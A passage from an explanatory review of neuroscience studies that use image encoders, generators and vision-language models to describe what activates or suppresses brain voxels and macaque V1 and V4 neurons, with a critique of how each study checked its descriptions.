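Grosbard and colleagues say that their edits establish causes only in the encoder, and that the encoder's relation to the brain is correlational. They also test each description on the same encoder that supplied it. If that encoder has learned to predict a body voxel's response from waves, adding waves to an image will raise the predicted response and the description will pass the test. BrainACTIV uses separate encoders, which is a better safeguard, but they were all trained on the same recordings.

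### Describing a monkey's neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, describe single neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and its neurons respond to simple features such as edges at a particular angle. V4 comes later in the visual pathway, and its neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The team used *digital twins*, which are encoders trained on recordings from individual neurons. They kept only the neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which were 438 in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%).

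The digital twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. The VLM Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed paragraph about each of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses, then uses these paragraphs to describe what activates the neuron. Working from text helps because VLMs are poor at comparing many images at once. For neurons active enough at rest to fall below their usual level, Gemini also describes the 15 photographs with the lowest responses, which gives a separate description of the suppressing concepts (Section 2).

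The descriptions were checked using new pictures that the image generator Imagen 4.0 drew from them. A program then moved, rotated and resized each picture to find its strongest effect on the digital twin. Random photographs went through the same adjustments. The table shows how many neurons had an extreme response, relative to natural photographs, to at least one picture.

| Description | In the most extreme 5%: described / random | In the most extreme 1%: described / random |
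|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 96.1% / 8.8% | 84.4% / 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% / 13.3% | 78.9% / 0.0% |
| V1, activating | 96.1% / 8.1% | 80.6% / 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% / 23.5% | 47.8% / 4.0% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons. Those for V1 also mention edges, contrast and fineness of detail, which neuroscientists already knew V1 neurons respond to, although nobody had told Gemini this. The descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons were much less successful, perhaps because it is hard to specify an exact angle or spacing in words.

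But the test is easier to pass than the percentages suggest. Only one picture per neuron has to succeed, and one natural photograph in twenty reaches the 5% threshold by definition. A description can also succeed by naming something that contains the real cause. To discourage this, Lad and colleagues instructed Gemini to write "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". But they generated new pictures instead of editing existing ones, so they can't tell whether the neuron needs the gloss, the roundness or the highlight. Removing only the highlight from a picture that activates the neuron would be a more direct test.

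### Where the words came from

The studies differ most in how they got from a visible difference to a description.

| Subject | Source of the response | Source of the words | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in a driving model | The model itself | The editing instruction | Raising the latent and measuring braking |
| Eye photographs and X-rays | The classifier itself | A panel of experts | The panel's own review |
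| Black holes and butterflies | Classifiers | The researchers, looking at pairs | A test of the pictures on people |
| Brain regions, with BrainACTIV | Predicted | CLIP scores for 16 categories | Agreement with earlier research |
| Brain voxels, with MINE | Predicted | A language model, using words from the encoder | Edits that add or remove what the words name |
| Monkey neurons | Predicted | A VLM, using written captions | New pictures drawn from the words |

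The driving study took its descriptions from the editing instructions, so nobody had to interpret a picture, but the result couldn't go beyond the ten changes on the list. A panel or research team that looks at the finished pairs may notice something nobody had thought of, such as the wisps around a black hole, but may also choose the wrong one of several changes. Of the six studies, only MINE tested its descriptions by editing images, so only MINE would catch a description of something that merely occurs alongside the real cause, provided the encoder responds differently to the two.

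That condition matters because the encoders learned from ordinary photographs. If nearly every photograph of a face also shows a body, the recordings contain little information about faces without bodies, so the prediction is least reliable when an edit removes the body. A driving model may also respond strangely to an unusual image, but that response is still the behavior of the model being studied, whereas an encoder's response is only a prediction and may have nothing to do with the brain.

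Some researchers do measure the brain's response, but to newly generated images instead of edited pairs. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) generated images to maximise predicted fMRI responses, then validated the method for whole regions by presenting images. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* describes how Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce used the responses of neurons in the visual system to determine how a generator changes its images. Wang warns that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be a trap, since people chose the test images and may have left out whatever the neuron responds to most. Showing BrainACTIV's or MINE's edited pairs to people in a scanner would combine a measured response with a controlled change, and both teams recommend new brain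 recordings as the next step.
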